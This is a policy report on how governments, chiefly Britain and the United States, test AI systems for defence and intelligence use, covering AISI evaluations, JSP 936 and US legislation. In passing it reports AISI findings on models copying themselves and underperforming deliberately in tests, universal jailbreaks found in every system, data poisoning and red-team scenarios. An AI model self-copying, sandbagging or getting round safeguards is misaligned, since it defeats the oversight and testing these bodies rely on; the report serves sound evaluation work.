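# Evaluating AI Systems for National Security Use: What Guidance Government Evaluation Bodies Should Provide

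## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system for national security use?

Armies, intelligence services and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate, summarise, search, write software and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Private companies supply most of it. Evaluating such a system for national security use means testing systematically whether it does a particular job well enough for the people who will rely on it, in the conditions under which they work. Officials use the results to decide whether to buy the system, which tasks to allow it for, and whether to withdraw it from service. Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test advanced AI, but the British one, which this section describes, developed around a different question, which was how much a model could help an attacker.

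### Models, systems and tests

A *generative model* is an AI model that produces text, images, audio or code in response to instructions. A *language model* is a generative model that produces text; an analyst might ask one to condense fifty foreign newspaper articles into a page. An *AI system* is the model together with its data sources, tools, interface, safeguards and operating procedures. Agencies usually buy the whole system. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, lists several commercial products for analysts, including Palantir's AIP and Scale's Donovan. These products take in an organisation's data, answer questions about it and draft summary reports. Two agencies could start with the same model and end up with systems of very different quality if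 only one connected it to a well-kept archive.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out several steps and uses tools with little human direction. Janjeva and colleagues imagined a team of agents working through publicly available material around the clock, with one on cyber threats, another on counter-terrorism and a third on geopolitics, all passing hypotheses to human analysts. Errors can build up across steps, since a name an agent gets wrong in the second step may become its search term in the third.

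*Evaluation* is structured testing that measures what a model or system does and how well. In a 2023 trial at the US Department of Defense, an AI tool took ten minutes to complete the kind of request for information that could occupy several staff for hours or days. This measured the tool's speed, but the accuracy of its answer has to be measured separately. The same year, Professor Kenneth Payne came closer to measuring accuracy when he asked a language model to play an intelligence analyst and assess a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine. The model's training data ended before the invasion, so Payne could compare its answers with what happened. Its answer described an invasion as risky, with long-term aims that would be hard to achieve, which was roughly the middle of expert opinion at the time. The design is good, but a single scenario cannot show how often a model gets such assessments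 right.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An intelligence agency testing a summarising tool might build one from 300 old field reports, each with a list of the facts that a good summary has to contain. *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team might slip a forged report in among the 300 and check whether the tool's summary presents its contents as fact. *Assurance* means gathering, judging and communicating evidence that a system meets its requirements. For the summarising tool, that evidence would include the benchmark scores and the red team's findings, as well as the supplier's documents, legal advice and the experience of analysts who had tried it on real work.

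### Two kinds of evaluation

A *misuse evaluation* measures how much a model could help someone do harm. A *fitness-for-use evaluation* tests whether a system is good enough for a specified task and setting, and a model that passes a misuse evaluation can still fail this one.

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse all requests about making explosives. The model passes a test in which testers pose as terrorists and get no help from it. A counter-terrorism unit then gives the same model a seized bomb-making manual and asks for a summary that lists the ingredients, so that officers know which purchases to look for. The model refuses or, worse, returns a fluent summary that leaves out the chemistry. It fails the unit's test because of the same behaviour that let it pass the first one.

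The two kinds also call for different test designs. Misuse testers want to know the most that a model can do for a skilled user, because even one successful network break-in in ten attempts is alarming. They therefore give the model good tools and may switch off its safeguards. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's main public body for testing AI, spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Fitness testers care more about how badly a system performs in ordinary use, because a system that produces nine sound summaries in ten may still be of little use if the analyst cannot tell which one is unsound.

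One reason for this difference in standards, according to Janjeva and colleagues, is that an attacker whose malware or faked video turns out badly loses little and can try again, while a similar error by a defender could cause a serious security breach. Inaccuracy therefore matters less to the attackers that misuse evaluations focus on than to the agencies that want to use the same technology.

### What the AI Security Institute tests

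The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and that its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

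The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, is the fullest public account of the institute's testing. It draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable at the time of testing, and covers models released up to October 2025. AISI used automatically scored question sets, long written tasks, simulated computer networks, expert red teaming and studies with human participants. It usually ran each task ten times per model.

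| Area | What AISI's researchers study | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in code; attacking simulated networks | Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025 |
| Chemistry and biology | Scientific knowledge, laboratory instructions, troubleshooting | Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet |
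| Autonomy | Long software tasks; simplified AI research | Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Loss of control | Self-copying; deliberate underperformance in tests | The best success rate on self-copying tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | The effort it takes to get round a developer's defences | Testers found a way round in every system; one took 10 minutes of expert time, another more than 7 hours |
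| Societal impacts | Influence on people; spread into critical sectors | Over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social contact |

Most of this concerns misuse or loss of control. The last row is closest to everyday use, but it covers research on effects across the population, and a defence ministry choosing a summarising tool would learn little from it. AISI's methods are more useful to that ministry than its scores. For example, its "human uplift" studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, and an agency could run the same comparison with its own analysts.

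The scores also go out of date quickly. In the 2025 report, models still struggled with cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attacker has to string many steps together. A year later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range to date in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Zero Energy is better defended than the earlier range The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority, when it made its newer ranges more difficult.

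AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and cautioned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. These are strictly misuse results, but defenders also want the skill they measure. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) reported that two pilots with frontier AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. The Zero Energy runs do not answer the fitness question of whether a model that breaks into networks so well can also be trusted to guard one without damaging the systems it inspects.

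AISI took on more work during 2026, mostly of the same kind. In October the government had it working with the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to AI companies for independent evaluation of their models. AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

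These new tasks do not include judging the systems that the state buys for itself. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) proposed that AISI move some way towards that by helping to set the requirements for British firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure, which would support government procurement. They accepted that building up the country's assurance industry in this way would take AISI beyond its present remit as a security research body, and that ministers would have to decide on it. They did not want AISI to lead the public sector's adoption of AI.

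### The CETaS report of 2023

Janjeva and colleagues raised the state's own use of AI as an issue just as the government was setting up the institute. Between June and September 2023 they held interviews and focus groups with about 50 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. They chose participants for their expertise, then followed up names those participants suggested. This is a reasonable way to collect informed opinion in a field where much is secret, but it cannot show how common a view is. The news site UKAuthority reported that most of the experts thought unintended harm was getting too little attention. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that "many" interviewees rated such risks above those from hostile actors, but gave no count.

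The paper calls the source of this harm "improper AI adoption", meaning acquiring and using AI systems in inappropriate or misguided ways. Nobody in these cases intends damage. An organisation that fears being left behind buys a tool before it understands the tool's limits, then lets staff rely on it. Separate departments may each do this without sharing what they learn. As a warning from before generative AI, the paper cites the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 British postmasters faced prosecution over 14 years, mainly on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The comparison is apt mainly because the harm came from officials who treated the computer's output as proof. Testing the software alone would have caught its faults but not the officials' misplaced trust in it.

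This explains the first of their two requests to the new institute, which was to prioritize layered evaluation of the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around them, because risks can arise from the way these interact. The second request was for a central register of model and system cards. A *system card* is a structured document that records a system's purpose, supply chain, test results, limits and legal basis (a model card is a similar document for a model alone). Officials in one department could use the register to look up what others had found and judge whether a system suited their own task and appetite for risk.

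The authors also concluded that generative AI was too unreliable for the highest-stakes uses in national security. They made that judgement in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, and AISI's table shows how much capabilities improved over the next two years. A purchasing decision in 2026 should not rest on that judgement alone. One of their objections is still relevant: they opposed using these tools for decisions that need an explanation an oversight body can examine, and a more accurate model does not automatically provide that explanation.

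### What makes this setting different

Hospitals and banks also need reliable software, but national security work combines several conditions that make evaluation harder. One is a low tolerance for error, because a false statement in an intelligence report can lead to an arrest or a military strike. Janjeva and colleagues passed on advice from the chief data scientist at GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a co-author, who proposed treating a language model as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work goes no further until experienced colleagues have checked it. The advice only helps if they do check it. Janjeva and colleagues also cited research by Talboy and Fuller, who found that people tend to credit a system with more competence when it writes fluently, and may then hesitate to challenge it. Accepting a system's output without the checking it needs is called *over-trust*,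 or automation bias.

Much of the relevant data is secret. A supplier whose staff lack security clearance cannot test its product on the documents the product will have to handle, and an agency cannot publish its test questions for outsiders to criticise. A good score on public news articles may be weak evidence of how well a system handles intercepted messages full of slang and code names.

Some opponents also want the system to fail. A foreign intelligence service can buy the same commercial product and practise attacking it for months. It may also try to tamper with the data developers use to build or adapt a model (data poisoning). AISI's testers, who had far less at stake, found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. An agency can therefore learn little from average performance on typical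 inputs about how a system will handle inputs chosen by an enemy.

Because of legal limits on data, evaluators also need to test whether information can be removed from a system, which few commercial buyers need to do. An agency may hold intercepted material under a warrant, a legal authorisation that restricts what it may collect and keep, and may later have to delete some of it. Janjeva and colleagues warned that purging information from a large language model may be harder than removing it from an ordinary database, and recommended research into "machine unlearning", which aims to take specific information out of a trained model. They raised the problem without working through it, acknowledging that their team had no dedicated legal expertise. The difficulty depends largely on the system's design. Staff can delete a document, along with any copies and logs, if the system only looks documents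 up when a user asks a question, but traces may remain if engineers have trained the model on it.

Finally, the state depends on outside suppliers. Only very well-funded organisations can build a leading language model from scratch, so agencies buy access to one or adapt one that somebody else trained. They may know little about the training data and may not control when the supplier changes the model. An agency that tests a model on the supplier's servers in March could find a different one behind the same interface in June.

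## What testing rules already apply to defence and intelligence bodies?

Britain and the United States both have rules meant to detect changes in a model after purchase. British defence policy requires the armed forces to test any updated model in a system they use for its old abilities as well as its new ones. A January 2025 directive told US intelligence agencies to keep looking for unexpected changes in performance. Both countries' rules are fairly detailed about when testing must happen and who approves the result, but much less detailed about which measures to use, how many cases to test, or what score is good enough.

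### The Ministry of Defence's directive

The main British rulebook is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, sets policy for the whole of defence. This one distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommended good practice ("should"). It covers drones, weapons and office software, as well as language models for personnel work and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. It exempts common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, provided that the material they produce carries little risk. An assistant that drafts meeting invitations is therefore exempt, but the rules would probably apply if an analyst used it to condense intelligence reports.

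Project teams have to rate the ethical risk of each use of AI on a five-level scale that combines likelihood and impact. Minor and moderate risks stay with the command or organisation that runs the project. Major and severe risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

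The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if every precaution is in place and works as intended. For example, a team that wants a language model to summarise field reports might list analyst checks of every summary as its precaution. The team could then rate the risk as minor. If the analysts are too busy or too trusting to check, the rating was too low, and the wrong person may have approved the project. The paragraphs on rating call for evidence and expert advice, but not for a trial to show that the precaution works.

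Most of the testing rules in *JSP 936* (2024), a directive reproduced in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, refer to a system's *operating limits*. These are the tasks, data, users and conditions for which officials have approved the system. The directive's term for them is the operational design domain. Teams must verify that a system meets its written requirements and validate that it meets the user's needs. Both verification and validation must cover the whole range of the operating limits, including the boundaries and realistic unusual cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives something outside the limits.

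A team might limit use of the summarising tool to Russian and Ukrainian reports of up to ten pages. It would then have to test the tool on ten-page reports, bad scans and reports that switch between the two languages. It would also have to show that the tool does something harmless, such as declining the task, when given a report in Farsi.

Teams must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with confidence "commensurate with the risk" that a failure would bring. Where AI replaces people or older software, teams must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, and may then aim for the AI to perform at least as well as what it replaces. Matching past performance is a sensible baseline for a summarising tool only if somebody has measured how often analysts leave out an important fact. Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its performance "at an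 appropriate rate". If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

Some of these rules suit bought-in language models poorly. For example, teams must keep separate data for training a model, for testing it during development, and for a final check by an independent team. This is good practice for an organisation that trains its own image classifier. But a ministry that rents a language model usually cannot see the training data, so it cannot rule out that the model was trained on the public documents in the test. The directive partly addresses this problem. Teams must have as much confidence in bought-in AI as in AI built in-house, and they may need extra assurance staff where a supplier's evidence is inadequate. Suppliers who build on other companies' software must offer "compelling arguments" that this has not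 undermined confidence in the result, but the directive does not define "compelling".

Under the directive, knowing a system's overall performance and risk is enough to judge whether to use it, even if nobody can explain an individual output. This makes testing particularly important. Janjeva and colleagues earlier took a stricter position on decisions that an oversight body may need to examine.

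A team that cannot comply with the requirements may also tailor them if it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024.

### How defence organisations apply the directive

The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical guidance on AI, has been developing those tools. One is a common AI Assurance Framework, which some defence organisations adapt to their own work. The centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook gives an idea of what it expects. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook sets out recommended activities, the evidence each one needs and how to escalate problems. It includes checklists and templates for model cards and system cards, and treats assurance as a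 cycle that continues after deployment. Its legal and ethical section was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

Templates like these make it harder to forget a step, and they let teams read each other's results. But the "performance" box on a system card can still hold a figure from a weak test. To compare two cards, an official would need to know how each team chose its test cases and scored the answers.

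Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) are responsible for putting the directive into practice. Each organisation within defence has one, and the first report on their work, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), lists 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. RAISOs submit yearly assurance statements backed by auditable evidence and make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, but they do not test or certify systems themselves.

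The report describes the ministry's implementation as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had built the directive into their existing assurance processes. The most significant problem in all the officers' statements was a shortage of qualified, experienced people. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry acknowledged that turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task".

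The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. That may be right, but the ministry was assessing itself, and the report contains no test results, no count of systems by risk level and no example of a system that failed. The report shows that defence has appointed people to be responsible for testing, but readers cannot judge from it how well anyone tests.

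The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It is unclear whether that review took place.

### Rules for the rest of the British state

In September 2025 the government launched an AI Testing Framework for departments, agencies and other bodies across the public sector that build or buy AI. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), introduced it as modular because not every project needs every test. The framework, titled *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments may adapt it. It uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model alone, which can confuse readers.

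The framework is more useful to testers than JSP 936. It lists 21 quality attributes, including reliability, fairness and security, and suggests tests for each. For autonomy, it suggests that testers push a system beyond its limits and check that it hands over to a person. For generative AI, it suggests that they look at factual accuracy, harmful content and unpredictable behaviour. It also gives sample results, such as a model with 92% accuracy against a target of 90%, or an error rate of 5% for one group of people and 9% for another.

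These figures are examples, not thresholds, and they suit systems that sort things into categories. A model that labels emails as urgent or not urgent is right or wrong each time, so 92% has a clear meaning. A two-page summary is harder to score this way because it may leave out the most important fact even if every sentence is accurate. The framework calls for deeper testing as risk rises, up to outside audits or formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) for the most dangerous uses, but it leaves each department to decide what testing is adequate for its own system.

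GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 are outside the Ministry of Defence, so JSP 936 does not bind them. Most public information about their testing comes from people who work in the field. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. One government interviewee thought that assurance in national security was "generally done well", and described standard question sets, model cards and ethics panels. The agencies adopted AI before there was much of an outside market for assurance, so they built their own processes. Interviewees were less positive about defence, where they called AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". The contrast is plausible, since defence is much larger and has fewer specialists for its size, but the favourable view of the agencies comes from very few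 people, and outsiders cannot inspect the work.

GCHQ has publicly released Bailo, a program that stores models with their model cards and puts each card through a technical review and then a policy review. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, includes a template for a system card. Both help an agency record and review evidence, but they do not cover how to produce it. AISI's published test results do not cover this either, and it is unclear whether AISI or another British body has issued instructions for testing generative AI in intelligence work. Karner and colleagues found that no authoritative, independent organisation had the standing to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security.

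### The US Department of Defense

The United States has put more of its requirements into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1533 (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025) requires the Department of Defense to set up a team under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, and guidelines for evaluating those it is considering.

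The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements, assessment methods and time periods for validating models. It must also cover ethics and security, though other sections of the act deal with security in more detail. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Another provision lets the department rely on assessments by other federal agencies, which could allow a civilian evaluation body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to contribute.

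The act set four deadlines:

- 1 June 2026 for setting up the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI
- 1 June 2027 for completing the framework
- 1 January 2028 for assessing all major AI systems

Only the first deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The act requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step, but no public announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), written in April, described the team's work as still to come. Until the framework exists, section 1533 gives the department's buyers no method for testing AI systems.

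The definition of a "major" system also excludes tools with few users, however serious the consequences of an error. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it is connected to an important information system, and it supports military operations or the department's other functions. A tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets would therefore not qualify, although a personnel chatbot with thousands of users easily could. The new guidelines may still apply to the targeting tool, but the compulsory assessment by 2028 does not.

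The framework's usefulness will depend on how far it goes beyond a single score. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of the department's process for buying software, pointed out that many AI systems are probabilistic and hard to test exhaustively, and argued that assurance must cover changes in data and operating conditions as well as accuracy on a fixed test. Section 1533 leaves the team to decide how to do that.

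### US intelligence agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set their rules on AI in Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The director, Avril Haines, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and the new administration then made technical amendments. The text is now on ODNI's archive site, and it is unclear whether it is still in force.

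Under the directive, each agency needs a process for approving an AI system for a given use, and must repeat it before reusing the system. Agencies have to test for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose, and audit their systems periodically. They list their models in a shared register, much like the one Janjeva and colleagues proposed for Britain. An agency that expects a change to its AI to seriously disrupt another's work has to give at least 30 days' notice. Agencies may waive the minimum risk practices, but have to report each waiver within three days.

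Surprisingly, the directive does not apply when an agency tests a product to decide whether to buy it, unless the agency is also using the product in its operations. This exclusion probably made quick trials easier, but it also meant that the directive set no standard for the tests that purchases depend on.

The 2026 defence act partly fills this gap. Section 6603 (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*) requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards "in proportion to risk", including benchmarks and methods for common uses such as machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them, which would let an agency try a product on classified material first. The section does not name summarising or drafting, although its wording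 leaves room for them. Both are also harder to score than translation, for which a tester can at least compare the output with a good human version.

Section 6602 requires agency heads to "track and evaluate performance" of AI after they buy or build it, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions*, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. The section also requires officials to look for systems in one agency that others could reuse. Reuse saves money, but the earlier test results may not apply to the new use. A translation tool that works well on diplomatic cables might do badly on text messages between smugglers.

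Section 6603 sets no deadline for the testing standards. Directive 505 had already made the chief AI officer responsible for writing any standards needed to carry out the directive. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework "and accompanying standards", with the stated aim of faster adoption. The article did not mention the directive or a testing standard, though the new standards may include one.

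| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must test | Who decides | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 (UK) | Ministry of Defence staff | Performance across the operating limits, safe behaviour outside them, updated models | Depends on the risk rating, from the organisation itself up to ministers | No general duty; the ministry published a summary of officers' statements in 2025 |
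| AI Assurance Framework (UK) | Defence organisations adapt it to their own work | Whatever JSP 936 requires | As under JSP 936 | As under JSP 936 |
| AI Testing Framework (UK) | Nobody strictly; meant for all public bodies | Attributes chosen from a list of 21, according to risk | Senior project owners and governance boards | Departments are free to share what they learn |
| Section 1533 (US) | Department of Defense | Major AI systems, by January 2028 | The department, using the new team's framework | No; Congress receives briefings |
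| Sections 6602 and 6603 (US) | Intelligence agencies | Performance in use; models for common tasks, under standards to come | Agency heads track performance; the chief AI officer sets standards | Section 6603 has no duty to publish |
| Directive 505 (US) | Intelligence agencies | Unexpected changes in performance | Each agency | No; agency staff can review audits |

### Are the existing rules enough?

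In October 2025 an MP asked about requiring transparency, testing and accountability in private contracts for defence AI. The British defence minister Luke Pollard replied that JSP 936 already applies the same standards to bought-in systems as to the ministry's own (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2025). On this view, a further rule on testing would duplicate an existing duty.

There are also good reasons to keep the rules general. JSP 936 applies to both bomb-disposal robots and personnel software, and no single pass mark could suit both. It says that prescribing how to assure such a range of technologies is neither possible nor appropriate. The ministry reported that its own teams and industry had welcomed this flexibility, and the Army warned against "overly bureaucratic" governance. Karner and colleagues noted that common criteria for every type of AI might miss some risks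 and hold back fairly harmless uses. Detailed rules would also become outdated, given how much models improved between 2023 and 2025. Where failure could injure someone, the ministry's older standards for safety-critical software still apply.

Two teams can follow JSP 936 faithfully and still reach results that nobody can compare. One tests the summarising tool on 50 reports, sets a target of 90% of the important facts and checks it again after a year. Another uses 1,000 reports, a target of 99% and monthly checks. Each can argue that its confidence is "commensurate" with the risk and its monitoring rate "appropriate". A senior official choosing between their systems, or deciding whether to approve just one, has no common standard to use.

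This problem extends beyond defence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance in public services, and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. To work out what to look for, the researchers first had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human labels. They did this across eight configurations and over five repeats with nothing changed. Repeating a test shows whether a system gives the same answer to the same question. JSP 936 contains no explicit instruction to repeat tests, although language models' answers can vary from one run to the next.

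People who work with the directive report similar difficulties. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 had been useful in "anchoring and orientating" discussions but needed more detail, and that assurance companies struggled to tell which criteria to apply. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI. They judged the directive a sound foundation that still needed methods and guidance, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

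The critics have the stronger argument, but it shows a need for methods rather than more duties. The defenders are right that a fixed pass mark for all of defence would be a mistake, though a method does not require one. Guidance could explain how to build a test set for summarising intelligence reports, how to calculate the number of test cases needed to support a claim, and which changes to a model should trigger a new test. The official who owns the risk would still decide what error rate to accept. In Britain, neither JSP 936 nor the cross-government framework provides this guidance for intelligence tasks. In the United States, sections 1533 and 6603 require officials to write similar guidance.

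British buyers may be the first to feel the lack of testing guidance. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), the Ministry of Defence has put software and AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years. Three months leaves a project team little time to design its own test.

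## What should an evaluation cover?

An evaluation should cover the model alone, the full system, the person using it, and the organisation with its legal setting. A project team with three months to buy a summarising tool may want to test only the model, because model benchmarks already exist and run automatically. Those benchmarks would not reveal faults in the rest of the system, or show whether its summaries could mislead a hurried analyst, which can happen even when the system is good. The team should derive its tests from the tool's intended use, which determines how much testing each of the four areas needs.

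### Four layers of testing

Evaluators can test the model alone with a benchmark, such as a set of old reports with a list of facts for each. This is the quickest way to find out whether a model drops the word "not" or confuses two towns with similar names.

A test of the full system also covers the software that finds documents, the instructions built into the product and the screen the analyst sees. Suppose the product splits long reports into pieces and passes only the first few to the model. The model summarises those pieces faithfully, but a warning on page 12 never reaches it. A test of the model alone would miss this failure, because the testers would have given the model the whole report.

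*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula B = f(M, S, C), in which a system's behaviour in use (B) depends on the model (M), the software and instructions around it (S), and the context of use (C). Testing the model alone cannot predict B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Its example is two hypothetical medical tools built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions at once, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

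The next layer to evaluate is the person using the system. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The summaries had no references to their source, according to the immigration law site EIN, so an official who doubted a sentence could not go straight to the passage behind it. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* reports that 23% of the people who used the summaries were not fully confident in them. A system test that scored only the summaries' accuracy would miss this problem.

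The last layer to evaluate is the organisation. West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv with intelligence that mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that the chief constable told MPs "We do not use AI" on 6 January 2026, but later wrote to say that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. Testing Copilot, or how carefully one officer checked it, would not have revealed that the chief constable didn't know the force was using it. Copilot is also the kind of office assistant that JSP 936 exempts when its output carries little risk.

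Legal problems can arise even if the tool is accurate and its users are careful. A legal opinion on the asylum tools, reported by EIN, noted that applicants do not see the AI's output and apparently do not learn that officials are using AI on their case. It argued that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate how well the tools perform before using them in decisions.

### Where the approach comes from

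*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The idea came from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to assess the safety of a whole system by checking each component for ways it could fail. This works poorly where people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even if every component works as designed.

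Their main example was misinformation. A capability test shows how often a model gets facts wrong, a study with users shows whether people believe the errors, and wider research can show whether trust in the media is falling. Their capability layer includes both the model and the system around it, but agencies benefit from separating the two because they may encounter the same model in several products. The systemic layer mostly concerns effects on society, the economy and the environment, but it also includes effects in smaller settings, such as how an AI system changes care in a clinic. For an intelligence agency, the equivalent is how the system changes the agency itself.

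Janjeva and colleagues introduced the three layers to British national security in 2023. They worked out a detailed misuse evaluation for political disinformation, with tests of how realistic a model's fakes are, how far they persuade people and how much the public trusts traditional media. They did not apply the layers to their case study of a tool for gathering and summarising open-source information.

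At first, few evaluators looked beyond the model. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reported that 85.6% of evaluations focused on capabilities, 5.3% on human interaction and 9.1% on systemic impact. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued that evaluators should also revise their early tests based on what happens after deployment. For example, if monitoring shows that AI-written code works but programmers misunderstand it, later tests should score how readable the code is.

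The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tried testing the same products at several levels. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes its pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers ran fixed prompts, attacked the applications, and had people use them for realistic tasks. NIST (2025) published example scores on a ten-point scale, where higher means riskier. Reviewers' ratings of an application that discussed television series without spoilers rose from 2.29 with fixed prompts to 3.58 in realistic use. Their ratings of a meal planner fell from 6.30 to 3.56.

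The fixed prompts therefore made one application look safer than it was in use and the other look riskier. One likely reason is that there were so few prompts. The meal planner was tested with only eight, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few real cooks would make. The pilot was small and its tasks were far from intelligence work, but the gaps were large enough to be a good reason not to rely on fixed prompts alone.

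Benchmarks still concentrate on the lower layers. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 11 benchmarks, and none scored whether an output helps its reader to check it. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of prominent benchmarks are presented as covering any of the difficulties of working inside an organisation. An agency that wants to test the upper layers will have to design most of the tests itself.

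### From a use to a test plan

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how evaluators can begin by asking the people who will use, manage or answer for a system what matters to them, then turning the replies into things they can observe. In the paper's example, a rail company is considering a tool that ranks job applicants. A manager asks, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?", so the evaluators measure productivity. A written brief also records which questions they can answer from the model's outputs and which only by watching people at work. The rail company is only an illustration, so it does not show that the method leads to better decisions.

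Their process stops before the choice of measures. A defence or intelligence team could take it further in five steps:

1. State the task and the decision that it serves.
2. Set the operating limits.
3. List the ways in which the system could fail at each layer.
4. Rank those failures by their consequences for the decision.
5. Choose measures, and something to compare the system with.

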